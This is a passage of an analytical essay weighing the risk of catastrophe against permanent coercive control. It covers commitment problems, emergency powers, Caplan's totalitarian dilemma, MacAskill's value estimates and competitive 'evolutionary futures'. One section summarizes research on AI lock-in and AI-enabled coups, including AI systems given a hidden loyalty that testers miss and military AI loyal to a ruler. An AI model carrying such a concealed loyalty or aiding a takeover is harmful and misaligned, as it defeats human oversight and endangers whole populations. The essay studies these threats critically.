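In both cases officials found new uses for the system during the original emergency or soon after it, and outsiders then managed to push back. Willcock could appeal to a court, and Singaporeans could complain in public. A system that could identify and stop anyone who organised a protest would make this kind of correction harder.

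### A promise to step down

Good intentions are not enough to solve this, as a short game shows. Citizens facing a danger decide whether to grant emergency powers to a would-be ruler, who promises to give them up afterwards. If they grant them, the danger passes, and he then decides whether to step down. Each number is the value one side places on an outcome.

| Outcome | Citizens | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
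| The citizens refuse, and take their chances with the danger | 0 | 0 |
| They grant the powers, and he steps down | 10 | 2 |
| They grant the powers, and he stays | −10 | 8 |

When the danger has passed, the ruler stays, because staying is worth 8 to him and leaving is worth 2. The citizens can predict this, so they refuse him the powers, since refusing gives them 0 and accepting would give them −10. Both sides would prefer him to take the powers and later give them back rather than have the citizens refuse, but they can't reach that outcome because nothing makes him keep his promise. This is a *commitment problem*. It can arise even if he sincerely means to leave when he makes the promise, because ten years later he may find that leaving no longer looks attractive.

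The citizens can solve the problem if they can punish the ruler for staying, even if the punishment isn't certain. Suppose he has a probability *p* of being overthrown if he stays, and he values being overthrown at −20. Staying is then worth 8(1 − *p*) − 20*p* to him, which is less than the 2 he gets from leaving when *p* is above 6/28, or about 21%.

But surveillance and a loyal police force reduce *p*, and the citizens have just granted the ruler these powers. A system that can catch nearly every terrorist cell can also catch most conspiracies against the government. If the ruler has also committed crimes in office and expects to go to prison when he leaves, stepping down might be worth −5 to him instead of 2, and the citizens would then need a 46% chance of overthrowing him.

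Augusto Pinochet's departure in Chile fits this reasoning fairly well. He lost a plebiscite on his rule in 1988 and sought extraordinary powers, but the other members of the junta refused, and the head of the air force told reporters that Pinochet had lost. Leaving was also fairly comfortable for him, because an amnesty covered many of the regime's early crimes and he remained commander of the army until 1998.

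If the danger is so bad that the citizens in the game value refusing at −20, they will grant the powers even when they are certain that the ruler will stay in power. This is Hobbes's bargain, and Bostrom's scenarios are meant to be bad enough for people to accept it.

### Emergency powers in practice

In a crisis, the Roman Republic gave one man, the dictator, sweeping power for at most six months. For about three centuries dictators gave up that power, partly because they led armies of citizens and lived among nobles who expected their own turn in high office. By the first century BC, generals had armies more loyal to them than to the state. Sulla marched on Rome and became dictator without a time limit, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC, and although senators murdered him within weeks, the republic never recovered.

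Modern cases are also mixed. Britain's wartime government could detain people without trial and direct workers to particular jobs, yet voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, before Japan had surrendered. In Germany, the Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament, which extended it. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the murder of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it until 2012, through the whole of Hosni Mubarak's presidency.

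In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This is consistent with the commitment problem, but it doesn't prove that the emergency powers caused the decline. Countries declare emergencies during wars, riots or economic crises, which can damage democracy on their own. A leader who already plans to take over also has a good reason to declare an emergency.

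A 75% increase also matters less if the starting risk is small. A country with a 4% chance of decline in an ordinary year would have a 7% chance in an emergency year, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage. But the emergency in the temporary case lasts for decades, and the risk accumulates. At 7% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without a decline is 11%, compared with 29% at 4%.

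### Why totalitarian regimes ended

If a ruler does stay, something else may still end his regime. The best-known account of how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended is the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Caplan asks whether those regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident.

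He thinks they were largely accidental. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Economic failure did not bring either system down. Communist rule was very secure while millions were starving, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

Caplan thinks the weak point was succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system even faster. Decades later the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan argues that a regime that cared only about survival would have considered only hardliners for the leadership and killed anyone like Deng.

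The successors changed course largely because they could see freer countries. People there were plainly richer and happier, and party officials travelled more than anyone else, so the most powerful people had the best opportunity to lose faith. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it could not borrow ideas and would fall behind its rivals, perhaps so far that they could conquer it easily. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma in an early summary of the chapter, published on Econlib in 2005.

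A world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could leave. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and mass departures through Hungary in 1989 helped bring down the regime.

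Caplan's account covers very few cases, as he says, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc is close to a single event. It also explains the end of *totalitarianism* rather than the end of coercive control. Deng's China was much less murderous than Mao's, but its people could not vote the party out, and still can't. In a larger sample, the death of a ruler changes even less. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 in *When Dictators Die*, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases.

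### Caplan's 5%

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and last for at least a thousand more, at 5%. He offers the number to make the debate more precise and admits that it involves a lot of guesswork. He also gives some conditional estimates:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
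| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the biggest difference to the risk, a factor of 250. But the estimates are hard to reconcile. If a single world state carries a 25% risk, the overall risk can be as low as 5% only if the chance of a single world state is 20% or less. Elsewhere in the chapter, Caplan says that a world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the overall risk should be above 12.5%. He may have meant a looser federation there, but then it isn't clear which kind of world government his 25% covers.

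The 80,000 Hours estimate of below 1% covers roughly the next century. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are close. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's figure and both estimates rest on judgment. Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

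Caplan warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan replies that this is best-case thinking, and that a world government might do great harm for little benefit. He concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thinks people have usually exaggerated how intolerable their problems were.

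Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's system does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin democratically but might not stay democratic. They also disagreed about whether one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan thought that, with modern communications, nobody could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

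### How stable is stable?

A thousand years is much longer than any totalitarian regime has lasted. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 74 years and the Nazis for 12, while the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*).

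| Yearly chance of collapse | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

A regime with a 5% yearly chance of collapse would have to become about 70 times more stable to have even odds of lasting a millennium. That is a good reason for scepticism, but the calculation depends on knowing the rate. Suppose instead that nine regimes in ten have a 5% yearly chance of collapse, while the tenth has solved succession, has no rivals, and has a 0.01% chance. Almost all the ordinary regimes will be gone within two centuries, but the tenth has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, so the overall chance is about 9%. The average record of past regimes is therefore a poor guide to the long run, which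 depends on whether a much more stable kind of regime is possible.

### What AI could supply

Caplan thought that brain scans or genetic tests might one day keep people with secret doubts out of the ruling party, and that life extension might make succession unnecessary. He thought cameras would matter less, because regimes had already kept whole countries afraid without them by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

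Later writers have concentrated on AI, which 80,000 Hours thinks could continue to pursue a dictator's goals after his death. *Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes extremely hard to reverse. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can. They argue that with AGI, an institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

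They argue that a human ruler cannot pass on his exact values, because his successors grow up differently and interpret his words in their own way. A digital mind could store the values exactly, and later officials could consult it about any case its makers had not foreseen. AI systems could also take over the work of soldiers, police and administrators, so the institution would no longer depend on each new generation believing in it. Supervisors could compare these AI workers with the stored original and replace any that had changed. If the institution were already far stronger than everyone else, no outsider could force it to stop.

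Copying protects the stored values from decay. Suppose each copy of a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of developing an error in a particular digit between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, an error survives only if at least two copies have that digit wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million. Five copies reduce this to about one in a hundred million. Adding copies takes few resources, so this kind of decay need never be a problem.

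This is a convincing argument that *random* errors would not end such a regime. But it assumes that somebody can build AI that reliably pursues the intended goals, and that a large enough share of the world's power backs one institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely.

AI could also make it easier to seize power to begin with. A coup normally needs thousands of people to obey, or at least to stand aside, and each of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev. According to Bostrom, the plotters had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases at one point. The coup still failed within three days, partly because elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building.

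Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a few people could use it to replace the helpers they now need. They identify several routes. A head of state could order military AI systems built to be loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that testers miss and later systems inherit. Or a handful of leaders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

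In the game, such a ruler would face a much lower *p*, because he would no longer have to fear that his guards might refuse to fire. This scenario depends on AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, so we can't test it against the historical record of coups. But it could start in a single powerful country, without a world government.

### Does digital repression work?

There is more direct evidence on how less advanced technology already helps autocrats, most of it from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. After unrest, local authorities bought more of it. The researchers then tested whether it worked by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favored protest led to fewer protests in places that had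 already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

They also found that the companies with these contracts went on to develop more software, including software for commercial customers. The government's demand for control seems to have helped these companies innovate, whereas Caplan, in his dilemma, expected repression to make a country fall behind. But this is only one industry, and China's companies had plenty of contact with the rest of the world.

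Xu Xu (2021) studied an earlier system, a network of police databases called the Golden Shield, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*. A dictator who can't tell who his serious opponents are has to keep everybody reasonably content, for example by paying for schools and roads. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted the system, and found that afterwards they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and spent less on public goods.

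*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright, reported that autocracies that survived between 2000 and 2017 had used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. This cross-country comparison is weaker evidence than the Chinese studies, because rich and well-organised regimes may survive longer anyway and also be able to afford better technology.

All these results mainly concern control of the public, but insiders overthrow more dictators than the public does. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two thirds of them (205), while popular uprisings removed 32 and public pressure for democracy removed another 30. If facial recognition had prevented all the removals by uprising or public pressure,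 about 80% of the total would still have happened. This supports Caplan's view that cameras alone would not make totalitarianism last, although a ruler can also use them to watch his own generals.

Authoritarian government is not dying out by itself either. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. About 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. By V-Dem's measures, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic.

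### Reasons to doubt permanence

Conflict within the ruling group would be hard to eliminate. Any force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him, and Svolik's figures show how often this happens. AI soldiers would have no ambitions if they worked as intended, but someone would still have to give them orders, update their software and check their loyalty. A ruler who divides these jobs among several people creates potential rivals, but if he keeps them all to himself, others will fight for control when he dies or falls ill. Handing power to a machine would end the struggle, but he would have to trust it completely, since he could not take the power back if it had misunderstood him.

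Technical failure is another weak point. Majority voting between copies corrects independent errors, but not a fault that all the copies share. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at almost the same time. The more a regime standardised its guards and cameras, the more it would risk a failure of this kind. It could use several different designs instead, but then it would be harder to ensure that they all pursued the same goals.

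A world regime would also have no foreign enemy. Caplan cites Orwell's argument that rival totalitarian states help each other by keeping their people fervent, and a reader of his Econlib post noted that would-be despots usually justify extraordinary powers by citing a threat from abroad. Having no foreign enemy is an advantage of world government, but an imperfect one, because a regime founded to stop anyone from destroying civilization would always have internal enemies to point to.

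The fall of East Germany shows that a coercive state can collapse even when it knows a great deal about its opponents. By 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and a huge network of informers. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities did not open fire, and within a month the Berlin Wall was open. The leaders had lost the will to use force, and the Soviet Union was no longer prepared to use it for them. Automated guards would remove some of this hesitation, but only if the people in charge were still willing to give the order.

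80,000 Hours has similar doubts. It guesses that a dictator who tried to lock in his rule, with technology that made it possible, would have about a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because everyone else would have strong reasons to resist. It says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Even if a coercive order collapses, people may not become free. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) that transitions from one autocracy to another are about half of all regime changes. If each autocracy has a 5% chance of falling every year, it lasts 20 years on average, and if half of those that fall give way to another, people wait an average of 40 years for something better. West Germany became a democracy within four years of Hitler's defeat because American, British and French occupiers insisted on it. If a world government fell, no outside power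 would exist to do the same.

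## How much would be lost in a world that is safe but unfree?

Suppose a coercive order prevents catastrophes and lasts, as its defenders hope. Whether people should want it then depends on how good their future under it would be compared with a free but riskier one.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. *Flourishing* is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly get. He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do.

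| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| With all the risk removed | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| With all the shortfall in quality removed | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all the risk adds 2 points, and removing all the shortfall in quality adds 72. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. If survival were 65% likely and the future worth 50% of the best, the cautious end of the range MacAskill thinks reasonable, the quality problem would be only 1.9 times as large as the survival problem. He counts a future as worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction soon. If a world where a hundred billion people lived happily and freely on a restored Earth without war were worth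 only 10%, we ought to prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse admit that such views are not intuitively obvious, but they conclude that most decent futures do fall far short of the best.

Free people could also cause much of the 72-point shortfall, for example by mistreating conscious software, so that figure doesn't measure how much would be lost without freedom. It covers the size of the problem but not how hard it would be to solve, which MacAskill considers the weakest part of his case. But the same multiplication works for the choice between freedom and control.

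### The break-even point

Take again the case where control raises the chance of survival from 80% to 95%. This time the rulers never hand back power, and the future keeps a share *k* of the value it would have had if people had stayed free. Control is better only if

0.95 × *k* > 0.80, so *k* > 0.80/0.95, or about 84%.

If control would reduce the value of the future by more than about a sixth, people should accept the danger instead. This threshold is the same whether a free future would be worth 10% or 90% of the best possible future, because that value appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

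The number of future people doesn't affect the comparison either, because it multiplies the losses on both sides. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) guesses that 100 trillion people will live if humanity lasts a million years at its present size, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. That is a good reason to care about small risks. But all 100 trillion people would also live under whatever order prevented the extinction, so if that order permanently made each life one millionth less good, the total loss would be just as large.

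*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world in which small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the future 5% worse at all later times. The gain in survival is worth 1% of the future's value, less than the 5% lost in quality, so the world government is the worse option. Someone following Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still choose it, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. The 5% is an assumption, though, and if the loss were half a percent, the world government would be the better option.

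These examples assume that control stays mild. Suppose instead that it has a probability *t* of turning into a permanent tyranny. The table shows how much of its value the future must keep if control stays mild, with survival still rising from 80% to 95%.

| Chance of tyranny | If tyranny is worth nothing | If tyranny is as bad as the free future is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 1% | 85% | 86% |
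| 5% | 89% | 94% |
| 10% | 94% | control never pays |
| 20% | control never pays | control never pays |

If a future under tyranny has no value, a chance of tyranny of about 16% cancels the whole gain in survival. If that future is as bad as the free future is good, a chance of 8% is enough. Free societies can also fall into tyranny, so mainly the *extra* chance counts against control.

MacAskill points out that a world on the brink of extinction is probably badly run in other ways too, which raises the threshold a long way. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. Average quality is still 10% and average risk is still 20%. If control cuts the risk by three quarters in either case, overall survival again rises from 80% to 95%, but control is now worthwhile only if the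 future keeps at least 97% of its value. The threshold is this high because nearly all the value is in the well-run world, where control adds just 1.5 percentage points of survival. People who knew they lived in the badly run world would have a threshold of only 69%, so finding out which world they were in before deciding would be very valuable.

The examples so far count only one century of danger. If the same danger returned in each of five centuries, a free world would have a 33% chance of surviving them all, and a controlled one 77%. Control would then be the better choice if a controlled future kept more than 42% of a free one's value, or 55% if control also carried a 5% chance each century of a tyranny that made the future worthless. The case for control is therefore much stronger if the danger is permanent, but people would also have to live under control permanently.

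### Freedom as part of a good life

Nobody can measure *k*, but there are several reasons to think losing freedom would lower it. The simplest is that freedom makes lives better. Barrett and Schmidt report evidence that freer societies are generally happier. Free countries also tend to be rich, so some of that happiness may come from money. The evidence also covers decades at most.

Many people also value running their own lives apart from any happiness it brings. A woman whose parents choose a kind husband and an interesting career for her may be very content and still have lost something that mattered. A mild guardianship could pass the 84% test if that loss is small, but not if choosing for oneself is most of what makes a life good.

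### Mill's argument from error

John Stuart Mill's argument for free expression in *On Liberty* (1859) does not depend on valuing freedom for its own sake. An authority that silences an opinion may be silencing the truth, and if it rules that out, it assumes its own infallibility. The opinion may also be partly true and supply something the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is completely right, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Mill also thought that people need to try different ways of life to find out which are good.

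History strongly supports this argument. MacAskill observes that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and savage punishments, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong. An order that nobody could change would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their achievements. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) adds that thinkers since Plato have designed perfect societies that now look dystopian, and recommends keeping many futures open and letting better arguments win over time.

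As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 50% chance that today's values contain an error that would halve the value of the future, and that a free society would eventually correct it 60% of the time and an unfree one 10% of the time. The free future is then worth 90% of what it could have been and the unfree one 77.5%, even if life is equally pleasant in both. The unfree future is worth 86% as much as the free one, which barely passes the 84% test. If the error would instead remove 90% of the future's value, the unfree future is worth only 73% as much as the free one and fails the test.

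These correction rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to judge. Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s after a long public campaign, as Mill would have expected. But Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs by decree in 1861, on harsh terms, while the United States had elections and free newspapers and still needed a civil war to end slavery four years later. Russia had just lost a war to Britain and France, which made its backwardness hard to ignore, but a world government would have no such rivals. Free debate makes correction possible, but correction can be very slow. Free countries still farm tens of billions of animals a year in conditions that MacAskill counts as an ongoing moral catastrophe.

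Mill's argument also leaves room for a good deal of policing. He thought a state could use force to prevent harm to others. For poisons, which have innocent uses, he suggested that sellers keep a register of who bought what, so that police could trace a murderer without hindering ordinary buyers. A world agency that kept such a register for dangerous pathogens, and let people attack it in print, would do little damage to the search for truth. The damage would be much greater if the agency could silence its critics, or if people grew guarded because they knew someone was listening.

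### Rights that totals cannot override

Someone who thinks people have a right not to live under uncontrolled power may reject the break-even calculation altogether. On this view, a large enough benefit does not entitle anyone to take that right away, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs.

Barrett and Schmidt set out the usual longtermist reply, which they call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument. When the stakes are very high, outcomes outweigh considerations such as rights. Institutions that affect the long-term future have very high stakes, because trillions of lives may depend on them. So we should choose those institutions largely by their outcomes.

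Both premises have critics. Some philosophers deny that small harms to many people can ever together outweigh a large harm to one. Others think it is neither good nor bad to bring new people into existence, which greatly lowers the stakes of extinction. Even on that second view, however, about eight billion people would be killed, and they have rights too. The premise about high stakes could also be misused in the way Cremer and Kemp fear, so it would be safer to require strong evidence of the danger, and a way to end the measures, before anyone invokes it.

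### Lives and hopes

One argument for accepting an unfree world is that billions of people would still fall in love, raise children and tell jokes, as people do under bad governments now. They would also keep some hope of freedom, which extinction would end.

People argued over this question during the Cold War with the slogans "better dead than red" and "better red than dead". The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) traced the first slogan to the ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that losing your freedom means losing your humanity. She doubted that anybody still believed this, and she thought that risking your own life for your country's freedom was very different from risking the whole species. But she considered the reverse slogan no better. She suspected both sides of being slightly dishonest, since people who said "better dead" privately expected civilization to survive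 the war, and people who said "better red" privately expected freedom to survive the tyranny.

In the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), the philosopher Sidney Hook argued against the hope that freedom could come later. He pointed out that resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free. A communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that hid the resistance, and the people who had argued for surrender would then argue for it again. Hook also rejected the idea that survival justifies any wrong, which he compared to excusing any brutality in the rush for the lifeboats.

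The worse life is without freedom, the higher the chance of regaining it must be for control to be the better choice. Suppose control raises the chance of survival from 80% to 95%. If a permanently unfree future is worth half as much as a free one, control is better only if people have at least a 68% chance of regaining their freedom. If the unfree future is worth 80% as much, a 21% chance is enough. Hook's objection is strongest in the first case, because 68% is a lot to expect when the ruler has every bomb in the world.

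### Huxley's contented world

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is a harder case because almost nobody in it wants to be free. Its World State came to power after a devastating war and an economic collapse, when people believed the alternative was destruction. It breeds citizens in castes, trains them from infancy to like their work, and gives them a drug called soma for any remaining sadness. Poverty, war and loneliness have nearly disappeared, along with serious art, family life and independent science.

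Whether this is a good world depends on what makes a life go well. MacAskill distinguishes three main accounts of wellbeing:

- *Hedonism* counts only how experiences feel. The World State does very well by this standard, though a hedonist could complain that it stops looking for ways to make people even happier.
- *Preference-satisfactionism* counts whether people get what they want. The citizens do, but only because the state chose their wants for them, and many versions of the theory exclude desires that people acquired in this way.
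- *Objective list theories* also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. By this standard the citizens are badly off, however cheerful they feel.

Robert Nozick tried to answer part of this question in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how life feels. But the refusal may partly reflect a dislike of change. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine they were already in one, roughly half chose to stay.

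Someone might think that hedonism and an objective list theory are equally likely to be true, and that Huxley's world would be worth 100% as much as a free one under hedonism but only 20% as much under the objective list theory. They should then value Huxley's world at about 60% of a free one, which is too low to pass the 84% test. This calculation works only if value under both theories can be measured on one scale, and philosophers have no agreed way to do this.

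Mill's argument also applies here. A free society that became convinced that only pleasure mattered could still build something like the World State, but the World State's citizens could never find out that other things mattered too.

### Could a lasting tyranny be worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours considers a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction or worse. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, does too, on the grounds that such a regime would trap vast numbers of people in misery with almost no prospect of anything better. In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet (2024) describes several philosophers of the early nuclear age who took the loss of individual freedom under a technological tyranny as seriously as human extinction.

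Losing a good future can make a tyranny at most about as bad as extinction, which loses all of that future. A tyranny is worse than extinction only if it contains more bad than good. Most people under cruel regimes try hard to stay alive, which suggests that their lives are usually worth living to them, although fear of death and duty to their families also keep people going.

The suffering of a minority can still make a world worse than nothing overall. Suppose 95% of people under a tyranny have modestly good lives, worth 1 each, and the other 5% suffer in camps, with lives worth −2. Simple addition makes the world worth 0.85 per person. But many people think suffering should weigh more than happiness. MacAskill roughly estimates that, given moral uncertainty, bad things deserve 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. At a weight of 4, the world is still worth 0.55 per person, but at 10 it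 is worth −0.05.

How much would be lost depends largely on the ruler. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that a permanent dictator could produce anything from the best possible society to the worst, depending on what he wanted. The paper also notes that a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, while a paradise ten times larger may not seem much better. If there is a low limit to how good a world can be but no limit to how bad, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell outweighs everything good that could happen, and promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. The paper treats this implication as a difficulty for the view that goodness has a low limit.

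On a scale where the free future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a permanent tyranny might be worth 50. Avoiding a 1% chance of it would then justify accepting at most an extra 0.5% risk of extinction. If the tyranny is worth 0, a 1% chance of it is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, and if it is worth −100, as bad as a 2% chance. Hobbes's bargain, in which people who would otherwise certainly die submit even to a ruler who will never leave, is worth accepting at 50 but not at −100.

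But believing that permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction does not justify causing extinction. MacAskill notes that it can be wrong to choose the better of two outcomes, for instance because doing so imposes risks on other people. A tyranny that looks permanent may also end. If permanent tyranny is worth −100, extinction 0 and a recovered free future 100, then survival under the tyranny is better than extinction whenever the chance of escape is above one half.

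## Would a free world turn out well if left to itself?

Free people might not decide what their future is like, although comparing a free future with an unfree one assumes that they would. If every country, company and family does what it must to keep up with its rivals, the world can end up in a state that none of them wanted, even without a tyrant. Defenders of central control can use this argument even if they set aside the risk of bombs and plagues.

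### A path nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the AI governance researcher Guive Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". This excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave every side a little unhappy, since the parties chose them. An evolutionary future may or may not be bad.

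Assadi's main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

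A way of life can come to dominate through a small growth advantage if the advantage lasts. Suppose that one of a hundred equal communities adopts a grim but efficient way of life and grows 1% a year faster than the other 99. After 500 years it has about 59% of the total population, and after 1,000 years over 99%, even if nobody in the other communities ever adopts its way of life.

Assadi also speculates about the future. Settlers spreading through space might lose out to those among them who put all their resources into reproducing and claiming more territory. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to love work, or to dread doing it badly. If consciousness didn't help them compete, they could even evolve into Bostrom's society of digital minds that feel nothing. Competition would then have changed what the world's inhabitants wanted, so stopping it later would not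 restore the old values.

The modern world doesn't look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which probably costs them money, and some constitutions and religious practices have lasted without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi thinks this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Many people now live far above subsistence and can afford to do unprofitable things, but if resources are limited, growth must eventually stop, and population may then catch up. Technology also changes so fast that conditions shift before any way of life can displace the others. In the example of the hundred communities, the efficient one has to keep its advantage for centuries to displace the rest.

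The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term *value erosion* for the danger that competition will permanently and drastically reduce how good the future can be, which would be an existential catastrophe. Farming is mixed evidence for this danger. It made life worse for many early farmers, but it also led to cities, writing and modern medicine, and few people would now undo it. Assadi does not claim to know how good an unchosen future would be. He argues that nothing guarantees that what wins will also be good.

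### Three ways to stop it

According to Assadi, any of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- A *world government* could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- *Strong coordination* could let separate states or groups do the same by agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves.
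- A *strong defensive advantage* could let a community ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

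If each term is 50%, the product is 12.5%. To get below 1% with all the terms equal, we would have to be about 79% confident that each safeguard would work even if the earlier ones had failed. That confidence is hard to justify, because whatever prevented a world government, such as distrust between great powers, would probably make strong agreements less likely too. But the calculation assumes that competition without safeguards leaves no room for choice. If it leaves some, as it seems to now, 12.5% is too high.

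The first safeguard, a world government, brings back all the dangers of central power. Assadi himself quotes Caplan on the risk of a global totalitarian state. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could start again and shape nearly all of the Earth's remaining habitable time. He suggests coordination between separate powers may be more promising.

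Agreements between countries have the same commitment problem as a ruler's promise to step down. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the land. But the land would make that country stronger, and it could then demand the rest, so the second country might prefer to fight now. One proposed remedy is for both countries to deposit large sums with a third party, with either losing its deposit if it breaks the agreement.

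Better technology for checking agreements would help too, but it could also help people cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but wasn't. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling bombs it had kept.

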